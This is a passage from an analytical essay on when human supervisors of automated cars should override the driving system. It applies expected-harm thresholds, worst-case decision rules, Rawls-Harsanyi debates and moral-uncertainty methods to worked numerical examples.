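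Sometimes the range is enough to decide what to do. All of it is above the early threshold of 0.4% and below the late threshold of 34%, so the supervisor should slow down in the early case and leave the wheel alone in the late one, whatever the true figure. The choice is harder when the threshold falls within the range. With h1 at 0.6 and h0 at 0.01, as after the second look, p* is 2.6%, so the supervisor should leave the system alone if the true figure is at the low end of the range and override if it is at the high end.

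A Bayesian would reply that the supervisor can still assign probabilities to the different ways the system's confidence might be wrong, which gives a prior over calibration errors. Averaging the failure probability over that prior gives a single value of p. If h1 and h0 are known, this average is enough to apply the rule, because expected harm is linear in p.

Suppose that when the alarm sounds, the system has a 1.8% chance of failing if the road is like those in the tests, and a 15% chance if it is a much more dangerous kind of road. A supervisor who thinks there is a 5% chance of the dangerous kind gets an average failure risk of 2.5% and should leave the system in control. A supervisor who thinks there is a 10% chance gets 3.1% and should override. Averaging gives an answer, but it depends on whether the supervisor chooses 5% or 10%, and few people could justify one number over the other.

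Records of similar scenes could help. Ríos Insua and colleagues use a standard method, the beta-binomial model, to learn how often a driver performs worse than expected after a takeover request. The same method could estimate how often the driving system fails in a certain kind of scene. It starts with a prior described by two numbers, a and b, which act like a failures and b successes already observed. After f failures in n new scenes, the estimated failure probability is:

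(a + f) / (a + b + n)

The table compares two priors with the same starting estimate of 1%. One has the weight of 100 earlier scenes, and the other has the weight of 10.

| Prior | Estimate after no failures in 20 scenes | Estimate after 2 failures in 20 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 99 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 0.3% | 7.0% |

After two failures, the estimate of p is just below the 2.6% threshold under the heavier prior and far above it under the lighter one. After no failures, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the early threshold of 0.4%. Both analysts began with the same best guess and saw the same evidence, yet they would give a supervisor opposite instructions. Several hundred scenes would bring the estimates together, but a company with records of that many similar scenes would have less reason to doubt its calibration.

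The records also have gaps where they are most needed. If supervisors usually override near roadworks, the company will have few observations of the system handling roadworks alone and must fill the gap with simulations that may share the system's mistakes.

Averaging p alone can also give the wrong answer when the same hidden cause affects both the system and the supervisor. Suppose the road is equally likely to be dry or icy and nobody can tell which. On a dry road, p is 1% and h1 is 0.2. On ice, p is 9% and h1 is 0.9, because a person cannot stop the car easily either. Using the averages, 5% for p and 0.55 for h1, an override would prevent a crash 2.25% of the time. The true figure is 0.85%, because most of the failures happen on ice, where overriding rarely helps. With h0 at 0.01 and c/L at 0.0005, the harm an override adds is equivalent to about a 1% chance of a crash. A supervisor using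 the averages would therefore override when leaving the system alone has the lower expected harm. To avoid this error, the prior has to cover the supervisor's chance of success as well as the system's calibration.

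## What do worst-case rules recommend?

A supervisor who cannot defend any single value of p may prefer a rule that does not need one. The best known is the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists maximin among four rules for choosing when the outcomes have no known probabilities. The others are Leonard Savage's minimax regret, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason and Hurwicz's criterion.

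The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous outside decision theory. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. Any of them could turn out to be the worst-off person, so Rawls argued that they would choose rules that made that person as well off as possible. Leben's *Ethics for Robots* (2019) gives the example that nobody would agree to enslave the Norwegians without knowing whether they were Norwegian themselves.

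### Where maximin works and where it has no answer

Maximin is most useful when one act has a much milder worst outcome than the other. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped at a junction and a remote assistant must decide whether to let it turn. Turning could kill someone, while the worst result of waiting is a delay, as long as the car is not blocking an ambulance. Maximin recommends waiting, and the assistant can apply it without judging the software's calibration.

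In a moving car, by contrast, the worst outcome is a fatal crash whether or not the supervisor overrides the system. An override may fail to prevent a crash, or may cause one that the system would have avoided. Maximin therefore gives no reason to prefer either act, whether there are five seconds left or one, and whether the alarm is right 1% of the time or 99%.

If we also count the jolt that every override causes, the worst outcome of overriding is a crash plus a jolt, which is slightly worse than a crash alone. Maximin would therefore forbid every override, even one almost certain to save a life. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. It doesn't help, because either act can end in a crash or in no crash, and only the jolt distinguishes the two acts' outcomes.

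### Two rules for a range of probabilities

Supervisors usually know something about p, even if they cannot give a single figure. Maxmin expected utility uses a set of plausible probabilities and picks the act whose worst expected result is best. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give the value of an act f as:

J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P ∈ C }

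Here C is the set of probability distributions the person takes seriously, and u is the utility of an outcome. The integral is the act's expected utility under one distribution P, and the minimum is the lowest expected utility the act has under any distribution in C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which preferences this formula represents. Most of their conditions are standard, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). The two more distinctive conditions are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion means that hedging between two equally attractive acts never makes a person worse off. Certainty-independence means that mixing two acts with the same sure outcome does not change which the person prefers. A person with such preferences may choose to bet on a fair coin rather than on a bent coin of unknown bias, whichever side of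 the bent coin is on offer.

For the supervisor, the set C is a range of values for p, from p_min to p_max. The expected harm that an override avoids is:

pL − [p·h1 + (1 − p)·h0]L − c = (1 − h1 + h0)(p − p*)L

This is positive when p is above the threshold, negative when p is below it, and proportional to the distance between them. If h1 is greater than h0, as in both the early and the late case, each act has its highest expected harm at p_max. Maxmin expected utility compares the two acts at that point, so the supervisor should override if:

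p_max > p*

Minimax regret picks the act whose greatest possible shortfall from the best available act is smallest. Savage's rule has the same problem as maximin when the supervisor applies it to outcomes, because either act could lead to a crash that the other would have avoided. Comparing expected harms across the range solves this. If p is above the threshold, leaving the system alone is the mistake, and the regret is greatest at p_max. If p is below the threshold, overriding is the mistake, and the regret is greatest at p_min. Overriding has the smaller maximum regret if p_max − p* is greater than p* − p_min, which is the same as:

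(p_min + p_max) / 2 > p*

The supervisor should therefore override if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. The next table applies both rules to the early and late cases, with a wide range for p in each. Harms and regrets are in crashes per 10,000 alarms and include the fixed harm of overriding.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Range of p | 0.2% to 15% | 5% to 50% |
| Override threshold, p* | 0.4% | 34% |
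| Highest expected harm of leaving the system alone | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Highest expected harm of overriding | 472 | 4,755 |
| **Choice under maxmin expected utility** | Override | Override |
| Greatest regret from leaving the system alone | 1,028 | 245 |
| Greatest regret from overriding | 11 | 430 |
| **Choice under minimax regret** | Override | Leave alone |

In the early case, both rules favour overriding by a wide margin, because slowing down unnecessarily does very little harm, while leaving the system alone could be a serious mistake. In the late case, grabbing the wheel lowers the highest expected harm by about 5%, so maxmin expected utility favours it. But grabbing the wheel adds more harm if p is 5% than it prevents if p is 50%, so minimax regret favours leaving the system alone.

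Both rules also favour overriding in the case that the expected-harm rule left open, where p was between 0.6% and 5.7% and the threshold was 2.6%. The top of the range is well above the threshold, and the midpoint, about 3.2%, is slightly above it. Under minimax regret, however, a small change in either end of the range could change the answer.

Both rules favour overriding while there is plenty of time, because the threshold p* is then near the bottom of the range for p or below it. The threshold rises as time runs out. If p ranges from 5% to 50%, both rules favour overriding until p* reaches 27.5%. They disagree until it reaches 50%, and after that both favour leaving the system alone.

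The period of disagreement may be very short. If h0 is 0.05, the threshold reaches 27.5% when h1 is about 0.87, and 50% when h1 is about 0.95. In the earlier braking example at 20 m/s, h1 rose from 0 to 1 in one second, so it would pass from 0.87 to 0.95 in less than a tenth of a second.

### How pessimistic should the supervisor be?

Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of each act's best and worst results. The weight on the worst result, α, expresses how pessimistic the person is. Because expected harm changes in a straight line with p, applying the criterion to the range has the same effect as setting p to:

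α × p_max + (1 − α) × p_min

This rule gives the same answer as maxmin expected utility when α is 1, and as minimax regret when α is one half. In the late case, the supervisor should override only if α is above about 0.64.

Under Laplace's principle, the supervisor treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one of them. The recommendation depends on how the supervisor lists the possibilities. If they are "crash" and "no crash", p is 50% and the supervisor should grab the wheel in the late case. If they are all the values of p from 5% to 50%, the average is 27.5% and the supervisor should not grab the wheel.

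That average is also the midpoint that minimax regret uses, so a supervisor who used minimax regret because no value of p seemed justified would make the same choice as someone who thought every value in the range equally likely.

This match may not hold when there are more than two acts. Suppose the supervisor in the late case could also swerve hard into the next lane, with an h1 of 0.7 and an h0 of 0.1. The greatest regret would be 995 crashes per 10,000 alarms for leaving the system alone, 805 for the swerve and 750 for the original override. Minimax regret favoured leaving the system alone when the only alternative was the original override, but it now favours that override. Considering the swerve has reversed the choice between the other two acts, even though the supervisor rejects it. This makes the rule awkward for someone who has one second to act and may or may not think of swerving.

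### Caution about the supervisor

So far, only p has been uncertain. In the late case, maxmin expected utility favours grabbing the wheel only narrowly, and the calculation assumes that h1 is exactly 0.9. If h1 could be as high as 0.98, the highest expected harm of overriding is:

(0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.0005)L = 0.5155L

This is more than the 0.5L from leaving the system alone, so the supervisor should not override. The answer changes if h1 could be above about 0.95. A supervisor who assumes the worst about the system should therefore assume the worst about the rescue too. Otherwise, the comparison favours overriding only because the supervisor was cautious about the system and not about the rescue.

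The next table shows the late case under three assumptions about h1. As before, p ranges from 5% to 50% and h0 is 0.05.

| Plausible values of h1 | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 only | Override | Leave alone |
| 0.9 to 0.98 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 0.8 to 0.98 | Leave alone | Override |

In the last row, the two recommendations are reversed. Maxmin expected utility now recommends leaving the system alone, and minimax regret recommends overriding. Maxmin expected utility considers only the worst rescue, in which h1 is 0.98. Minimax regret also considers the possibility that h1 is 0.8, in which case leaving the system alone could add 745 crashes per 10,000 alarms compared with overriding, while the greatest regret from overriding is 470. Neither rule always recommends fewer overrides than the other, and a supervisor's doubts about their own ability can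 shift the two recommendations in opposite directions.

The early case is less sensitive to h0. Even if h0 could be much higher than 0.002, maxmin expected utility would favour slowing down unless h0 might exceed about 0.12, and minimax regret would favour it unless h0 might exceed about 0.10. Little is known about h0, but gentle braking with several seconds to spare is unlikely to cause a crash as often as one time in ten.

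### Leben's algorithm for unavoidable crashes

The philosopher Derek Leben has applied maximin to a different driving problem, choosing what an automated vehicle should do when every available action puts someone at risk. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) summarises the original proposal. For each action, the vehicle estimates every affected person's chance of survival and finds the lowest. It then picks the action for which this lowest chance is highest. If two actions tie, it compares their next-lowest chances, and so on. If they tie on every comparison, it chooses between them at random.

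In the summary's example, four pedestrians step out in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes and goes straight on, each pedestrian's chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's chance falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The lowest chance of survival is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, so under a worst-case rule the car brakes and hits the pedestrians. Braking has about 3.8 expected deaths, and swerving about 1.0. The rule would choose swerving if the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped, but swerving has far fewer expected deaths with or without the swap.

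Leben accepts that this result is counterintuitive but argues that any moral rule will produce such results if a machine follows it consistently. He also considers the objection that the algorithm rewards people for being poorly protected, since a passenger who is more likely to die has a stronger claim to be spared. The incentive is probably weak, because such dilemmas are rare and protection is useful in every other crash.

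In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben uses the idea to rank possible paths. A path's score is the risk to the person worst off on it, and the software steers away from paths with high scores. Leben predicts that this method would lead to more collisions in total than adding up everyone's risk, but might lead to fewer fatal ones. He proposes testing this in simulations with millions of interactions, but gives no results.

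In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) rejects Leben's answer to how a vehicle should divide unavoidable risks. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) makes two further objections to algorithms like Leben's. First, the number of people a collision would involve may be uncertain, which makes each person's chance of survival uncertain too. Second, the algorithms consist of explicit rules, whereas driving software generally relies on neural networks that learn how to behave without such rules. Keeling thinks philosophers should use imagined crashes to find out what makes an act right, and then work with engineers and others affected to judge the ethical stakes of each design decision.

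Neither philosopher was writing about supervisors. Keeling discusses only Level 5 vehicles, which need no supervision. Leben focuses mainly on Levels 4 and 5 but thinks the approach could also be relevant at Levels 2 and 3.

Leben's rule can favour intervention by a supervisor even when it raises the total risk. Suppose that in the late case there is a 20% chance that the system will hit a pedestrian. If the supervisor swerves, the pedestrian's risk falls to 18%, but a cyclist in the next lane now faces a 4% risk. If a collision would be equally deadly for either person, the expected-harm rule favours leaving the system alone, because swerving raises the total risk from 20% to 22%. Leben's rule favours swerving, because it compares only the worst-off person's risk, which falls from 20% to 18%. In this example, it would favour swerving however small the benefit to the pedestrian, as long as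 the cyclist's risk stayed below 20%.

Keeling's objection about missing knowledge is stronger for a supervisor than for a vehicle, because a person with two seconds to act cannot estimate each nearby person's chance of survival. The objection about explicit rules is weaker, since people can follow a rule if it is short enough.

### Harsanyi's criticism and the replies

The best-known attack on maximin is *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi's 1975 review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Harsanyi argues that the principle leads to absurd decisions because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. A passenger who followed it strictly would turn down a taxi ride to a job interview because the taxi might crash. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil of ignorance should instead assume they were equally likely to be anyone, and choose the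 rules with the highest expected utility.

Leben illustrates the dispute with six people and two ways of sharing goods. Either everyone gets 10 units, or one person gets 120 and the rest get nothing. Maximin favours the equal shares, while Harsanyi's rule favours the unequal ones because someone with a one-in-six chance of being each person would expect 20 units from them and 10 from the equal shares.

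Leben concedes that Harsanyi is right if people behind the veil know how many of them will receive each share. But he replies that Rawls's veil is "thick" and hides those numbers. Without them, nobody can calculate the chance of being badly off, so it makes sense to protect the worst position. Leben adds that maximin is better at getting self-interested people to cooperate, which he takes to be the purpose of morality.

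These replies offer little support for using maximin in a car. A supervisor isn't behind a thick veil, because an alarm, the car's speed and the look of the road are all evidence about p. Ignoring that evidence would not make the supervisor more impartial. The argument about cooperation also doesn't obviously apply to one person deciding whether to brake.

Others deny that Rawls made a mistake about probability. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi model different moral ideals. Rawls's version of the choice represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view that adds up everyone's utility. On this view, whether to allow probabilities is a moral question about how to treat people. For a supervisor, this matters most when an override moves risk from one person to another, as in the example of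 the pedestrian and the cyclist, and less when the same people are in danger either way.

Some positions fall between maximin and utilitarianism. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but points out that total utility is only one of many things that morality might require people to maximise. One alternative, proposed by the philosopher Lara Buchak and discussed in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, weights people's interests according to how well off they are compared with others. If the worst-off person's interests had enough extra weight, a supervisor would accept a limited increase in total risk to protect the pedestrian.

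A weaker form of Harsanyi's complaint also applies to maxmin expected utility. The rule gives full weight to the highest value of p in the range, however doubtful that value is, though it doesn't respond to every conceivable disaster. In the late case, lowering the top of the range from 50% to 33% reverses the rule's recommendation.

The problem is worst when the supervisor claims to know nothing, so that p could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Maxmin expected utility then compares the acts as if a crash were certain, so h0 has no effect and the supervisor should override whenever the attempt's chance of success exceeds c/L. Minimax regret uses a midpoint of 50%, which is also above the late threshold of 34%. Both rules would have the supervisor grab the wheel solely because of ignorance about the system.

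The range therefore has to come from evidence. A company could set the top of it at the highest failure probability that its records do not rule out with 95% confidence. If the system had handled n similar scenes without a failure, the top of the range would be below p* when:

(1 − p*)ⁿ < 0.05

Eight such scenes would be enough to get below the late threshold of 34%, and both rules would then favour leaving the wheel alone. Getting below the early threshold of 0.4% would take about 840, far more than a company is likely to have for an unusual stretch of roadworks. Until it has them, maxmin expected utility would still favour slowing down early.

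## How should doubt about what is morally right affect the choice?

Records of similar scenes can narrow the range for p, but they cannot show whether causing a crash is worse than letting one happen. Two supervisors might agree that the system has a 50% chance of crashing and agree on how likely an override is to help, yet disagree about whether to grab the wheel. One of them may think steering into a cyclist is much worse than failing to save a pedestrian.

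A single supervisor can also be torn between those two opinions. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and it can remain even when the supervisor knows all the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who knows exactly how many children her £20 would protect from malaria but not whether she is obliged to donate it. A supervisor is usually uncertain about both the facts and morality. The chance of acting wrongly because of a mistake about either is called moral risk.

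### The moral questions in an override

The expected-harm rule counts every crash equally, but many people believe doing harm is worse than allowing it. On that view, a crash the supervisor causes should count for more than one the supervisor fails to prevent.

The supervisor's job may reverse this. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown cannot excuse himself by saying that he only allowed it, because preventing it was his job. The same seems true of a safety driver, and even more so of the driver of a Level 2 car, who remains the driver throughout. It is less clearly true of a remote assistant answering a single query from the car. The duty also has limits, since a lifeguard need not attempt a rescue that will probably drown somebody else. The duty may only cancel the extra weight on harm that the supervisor causes, without adding any to harm that the supervisor allows.

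An override can also move risk from one person to another. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel, 2025) lists several tests for whether this is acceptable. One compares total benefits with total risks. Another requires that the people exposed have agreed to the risk after learning about it, and a third requires that the risk belong to a fair system that works to their advantage. A robotaxi passenger may have agreed to some of the car's risks, but a cyclist in the next lane has not. A swerve towards the cyclist could therefore pass the first test but fail the second.

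### What people think a car should do

In two experiments, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people about what an automated car should do when it might hit someone (*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*). The Society for Risk Analysis' *To Crash or Swerve?* describes the first experiment, in which 872 people read about a car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car could stay in its lane and brake hard, or swerve and endanger a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance of hitting the bystander was either 50% or unknown.

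Nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. When both risks were 50%, people still found staying in the lane more acceptable, although the expected harm was the same. About 70% preferred staying when the bystander's risk was unknown. But the probabilities also affected people's choices. Mobility Lab, in what appears to be a summary of the same study, reports that when the pedestrian faced the higher risk, 66% wanted an automated car to swerve and 75% wanted a human driver to.

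In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car's behaviour after learning what had happened. When the car had stayed in its lane, their opinion of what it should do did not depend on whether it had hit anyone. When it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving if there had been no collision, but fewer than 20% did if it had hit someone.

In these experiments, people preferred an option that included an emergency stop, so if the system is not braking, the supervisor has to override it to carry out that option. The results therefore do not show that people want a supervisor to hold back. They support braking in a straight line over swerving. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also argues that automated vehicles should not swerve to avoid someone in their path.

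Evidence about doing nothing is mixed. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) asked people about a car with faulty brakes that must kill one of two people, such as a child or an elderly person. Participants mainly wanted the car to ignore the victims' personal characteristics. That preference does not settle whom the car should hit, so the researchers offered three ways to decide. Participants found not intervening more attractive than choosing at random or alternating between the options.

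*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports a weaker effect. The researchers reversed which person the car would hit if it stayed on its path. If people strongly preferred inaction, this should have changed many answers, but about a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in both versions. In the group with the largest change, the share who did so fell from 38.1% to 29.1% when killing the pedestrian required steering towards them.

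Opinion surveys cannot show which view is right, and both of these studies described deaths that were certain to happen, whereas a supervisor faces only probabilities. The studies do suggest that many people would agree with a supervisor who gives some weight to the difference between causing harm and allowing it.

### Who should bear the risk?

Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that the answer depends partly on who created the danger. If three people race each other into the road without looking, a driver should not save them by steering towards one person on the footpath. If the three are instead marathon runners sent onto an open road by a misleading sign, the driver may steer towards the one person, because none of the four is responsible for the danger and fewer people would be at risk.

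Kauppinen considers people "liable" to bear a risk if they could have foreseen that their action might create a dangerous situation, acted voluntarily, and could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice. Liability is a matter of fairness and does not imply blame. Someone who can direct an unavoidable risk should normally direct it towards people who are liable rather than people who are not.

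Suppose a well-maintained automated car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or plunge into a ravine with its user. Kauppinen concludes that the car's programmers should direct most of the risk to the user, because the user chose to travel in a machine that foreseeably endangers others and the sunbather did nothing risky. Because a careful user is liable only to a low degree, the car might even choose at random, with a four-in-five chance of endangering the user rather than the sunbather.

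The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin hold that such a user acted no differently from other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability, since somebody has to bear the cost of the user's choice. This reply is less convincing for a robotaxi passenger who had no reasonable alternative, such as someone trying to reach a hospital. Kauppinen's own conditions would excuse that passenger.

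The argument may apply differently to supervisors inside and outside the car. Kauppinen leaves open whether drivers may refuse to sacrifice themselves, but thinks that a neutral person steering the car by remote control would have to direct the risk toward the driver. A remote supervisor resembles that neutral person, while a safety driver's own life may be at stake.

In the earlier example, a swerve reduced a pedestrian's risk from 20% to 18% but exposed a cyclist to a 4% risk. If the pedestrian ran into the road recklessly and the cyclist was riding carefully, Kauppinen's principle counts against swerving. If the pedestrian was crossing properly and the 4% risk fell on the car's passenger instead, the principle gives the swerve some support, though the passenger's low liability might not justify the higher total risk.

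Kauppinen thinks people recognise recklessness much better than machines do. He suggests that human drivers might take control where collisions with other people are likely, even if this leads to more accidents overall. They would need to drive through the whole area, because a supervisor who takes over about a second before a collision, as drivers typically did in the simulator study of silent failures, has no time to judge who is responsible for the danger.

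### Weighing moral views by credence

MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating moral uncertainty in the same way as uncertainty about facts, as long as the moral views are comparable. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is its choiceworthiness under each moral view, weighted by the person's credence in that view and summed:

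EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in moral view Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of act A under that view. The person should choose the act with the highest total. If a lower expected harm makes an act more choiceworthy, a supervisor can instead weight the expected harms by credence and choose the act with the lowest total.

Suppose a supervisor is unsure whether to count all crashes equally (the equal-weight view) or to count a crash caused by an override as w times as bad as any other (the caused-harm view). The override threshold becomes:

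p* = (w × h0 + c/L) / (1 − h1 + w × h0)

The table uses the same early and late cases as before.

| Moral view | Early threshold | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight view (w = 1) | 0.4% | 34% |
| Caused-harm view (w = 5) | 1.5% | 72% |
| Half credence in each | 0.9% | 60% |

Splitting credence equally between the two views has the same effect as a weight of 3. The late threshold of 60% is higher than 53%, the midpoint between 34% and 72%, because more is at stake under the caused-harm view.

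Moral uncertainty therefore matters a lot in the late case. In the early case, all three thresholds are below the 1.8% chance of a crash after the alarm, so the supervisor should still slow down. The margin is not large, since a weight above about 6 would reverse that advice.

These figures count a failed rescue as a crash that the supervisor allowed. This is reasonable if the car hits the person it would have hit anyway, but not if a failed swerve kills somebody else. If every crash after an override were given five times the moral weight, overriding would not be the better choice in either case. In the early case, for instance, three in ten rescues fail, so the weighted harm of overriding is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is more than the harm of leaving the system to crash.

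Suppose that in the late case p is 50% and the supervisor has 51% credence in the equal-weight view. That view favours grabbing the wheel by the equivalent of 245 crashes per 10,000 such moments, but the caused-harm view favours leaving the system alone by the equivalent of 755. MacAskill and colleagues think it reckless to follow the more likely view when the stakes differ this much. Under their rule, the supervisor should grab the wheel only with more than about 76% credence in the equal-weight view.

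Following the most likely view also makes the answer depend on how the supervisor divides the views. If the supervisor has 40% credence in the equal-weight view and 60% in the caused-harm view, the caused-harm view is the most likely. If the supervisor then splits that 60% evenly between a weight of 4 and a weight of 5, the equal-weight view becomes the most likely, although nothing important has changed.

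Expected choiceworthiness can also favour a compromise that no moral view ranks first. Suppose the supervisor could brake in a straight line, with an h1 of 0.95 and an h0 of 0.01. The table gives the weighted harm of each act, in crashes per 10,000 such moments, when p is 50%.

| | Leave alone | Brake straight | Grab the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight view | 5,000 | 4,805 | 4,755 |
| Caused-harm view | 5,000 | 5,005 | 5,755 |
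| Half credence in each | 5,000 | 4,905 | 5,255 |

Braking straight is second best under both views but has the lowest expected harm overall, because it is never far from the best.

### Do the views share a scale?

These calculations assume that a unit of harm means the same under both views. The caused-harm view implies only that causing a crash is five times as bad as allowing one, so we could count an allowed crash as 1 and a caused crash as 5, or an allowed crash as one-fifth and a caused crash as 1. A supervisor certain of the caused-harm view would act the same way with either set of numbers, as long as the fixed cost was scaled too. But for a supervisor with half credence in each view, switching from the first set to the second lowers the late threshold from 60% to 46%. If p is 50%, that supervisor would grab the wheel under the second set but not under the first.

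Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the scale problem and notes that it can arise even between closely related views. It is worse when the views disagree about what makes an act right. Some moral codes, such as the Ten Commandments, do not rank acts at all.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that comparisons between moral views are often meaningful. The first set of numbers has some support here, because a person who moves from the equal-weight view to the caused-harm view probably still cares as much about a pedestrian whom the system hits, but accepts an additional reason against hitting someone themselves. A person who thinks the duty to rescue strangers is weak might prefer the second set.

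For views that only rank options, the book proposes the Borda count, which gives one point to the option a view ranks lowest, two to the next, and so on, then weights each view's points by the credence in that view. With only two options, this means choosing the one with more credence behind it, so the supervisor loses the protection in high-stakes cases that made expected choiceworthiness attractive. Van de Poel objects that adding points from different views already treats the views as comparable.

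### Worst-case reasoning about moral views

A supervisor who cannot say how probable each moral view is might apply maximin to the views, choosing the act whose worst evaluation under any of them is least bad. Suppose p is 20% in the late case, and a third view, the duty view, counts every crash after a failure to intervene as five times as bad. The harms are again per 10,000 such moments.

| | Leave alone | Grab the wheel |
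|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight view | 2,000 | 2,205 |
| Caused-harm view | 2,000 | 3,805 |
| Duty view | 10,000 | 2,205 |

If the supervisor considers only the equal-weight and caused-harm views, the worst figure is 2,000 for leaving the system alone and 3,805 for overriding it, so the supervisor should leave it alone. Adding the duty view raises the worst figure for leaving it alone to 10,000, so the supervisor should override.

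The verdict thus depends on which views the supervisor considers and on the details of those views. Nine in ten of the crashes counted under the duty view would have happened even with an override. If the extra weight applied only to the 200 crashes that an override would have prevented, the duty view's figure for leaving the system alone would be 2,800. The supervisor should then leave the system alone even when considering all three views.

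Maximin also ignores how plausible each view is, so the duty view would have the same influence at a credence of 1% as at 90%. The rule does not avoid the problem of scale either, because it still requires comparing the 10,000 under one view with the 3,805 under another.

### Can an extreme view take over?

Expected choiceworthiness takes credence into account, but a view with very high stakes can still dominate the result. Makins calls this swamping. In the example above, if the supervisor divides the remaining credence equally between the other two views, about 11% credence in the duty view is enough to favour an override. If the duty view had a weight of 50 instead of 5, about 1% would be enough.

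Defenders can answer that the rule is meant to be sensitive to stakes. People wear seat belts even though they will probably not crash, and a small chance of doing something gravely wrong may deserve similar caution. A supervisor can also reject a view because of what it implies. With a weight of 50, the duty view would require grabbing the wheel late even if p were only slightly above 0.1%. Doing so in 10,000 such moments would prevent about one crash and cause about 500. That is a good reason to give the view very little credence, but the supervisor would have to be confident enough to put that credence below 1%.

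Makins proposes a different solution, in which people ask how much they would want each option if a given moral view were true, rather than taking numbers from the view itself. Their answers would put all the views on one scale, and an extreme view would have limited influence on the choice of a person who would care only moderately about its demands. This method seems better suited to choices about one's own life than to a supervisor's choices, because it would make a pedestrian's safety depend partly on how much the supervisor cared about acting morally.

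Another objection is that expected choiceworthiness leaves almost nothing optional. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, discuss someone who could save five strangers from a runaway trolley by sacrificing their own legs. Common sense permits either choice, but expected choiceworthiness makes only one appropriate unless the two are equally choiceworthy. A safety driver who could save a pedestrian by steering into a wall might face a similar choice. Kaczmarek and Lloyd would separate reasons that require an act from reasons that merely justify it, so the driver's claim to their own body could make refusing permissible without making it required.

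### Could the supervisor explain the decision?

Van de Poel rejects expected choiceworthiness for deciding which risks are acceptable, partly because of the problem of comparison and because its results are hard to justify to the people affected. He considers a government choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown during a pandemic. The government has 30% credence in utilitarianism, 50% in a view that puts protecting the most vulnerable first and 20% in a libertarian view. With his invented scores, expected choiceworthiness favours a full lockdown, with 31 points to 26 for each alternative. The Borda count favours a partial lockdown. Maximin favours no lockdown, because the libertarian view scores the other two options so low.

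Van de Poel thinks a government that chose the full lockdown would owe citizens moral reasons, such as the need to protect people at greatest risk, and that showing them its calculation would not be enough. Defenders of the method might reply that a sound procedure is enough justification, as in a democratic vote, or that making the right decision matters more than explaining it. He answers that one decision-maker's private credences lack the legitimacy of a vote, and that it is disputed whether the method makes right decisions more likely.

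The objection is weaker when the moral views differ only in how much weight they give one kind of harm. A supervisor who did not take the wheel when the chance of a crash was 50% could explain that causing a collision might be worse than failing to prevent one, and that the override would probably have failed anyway. The decision would be much harder to explain if it depended on a moral view that the supervisor gave only a 1% chance of being true.

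Van de Poel prefers deliberation, in which people weigh reasons from different moral theories and treat doubt about those theories as one more consideration. One method is to imagine each way a decision could turn out and ask whether it would still seem acceptable afterwards. An early, gentle slowdown that proves unnecessary would be easy to defend, unlike a late swerve that kills a cyclist when the system would have handled the situation safely.

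He also argues that moral doubt can itself be a reason to take precautions or look for other options. This favours acting while a gentle override is still possible, since the equal-weight, caused-harm and duty views all support slowing down after the early alarm. But he does not offer a complete procedure, and such deliberation takes far longer than a supervisor has on the road, so most of it would have to happen before the trip.

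## How can a decision rule be turned into instructions and alarms?

The override threshold also has to be calculated before the trip, because nobody can work it out in two seconds. A company can use the result in at least four ways. It can give supervisors a standing instruction, list the signs that call for an override, set the risk level at which an alarm sounds, or program the car to slow down before it asks for help.

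| Method | Who or what notices the problem | What it assumes | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | The supervisor | Doubt arises while there is still time to act | Needless overrides if the wording is loose, late ones if it is strict |
| Observable trigger | The supervisor, watching for a listed sign | The sign is common before failures and rare otherwise | Failures without the sign |
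| Alarm threshold | The software | The designer knows roughly how many alarms will be false on the road | Supervisors who stop responding |
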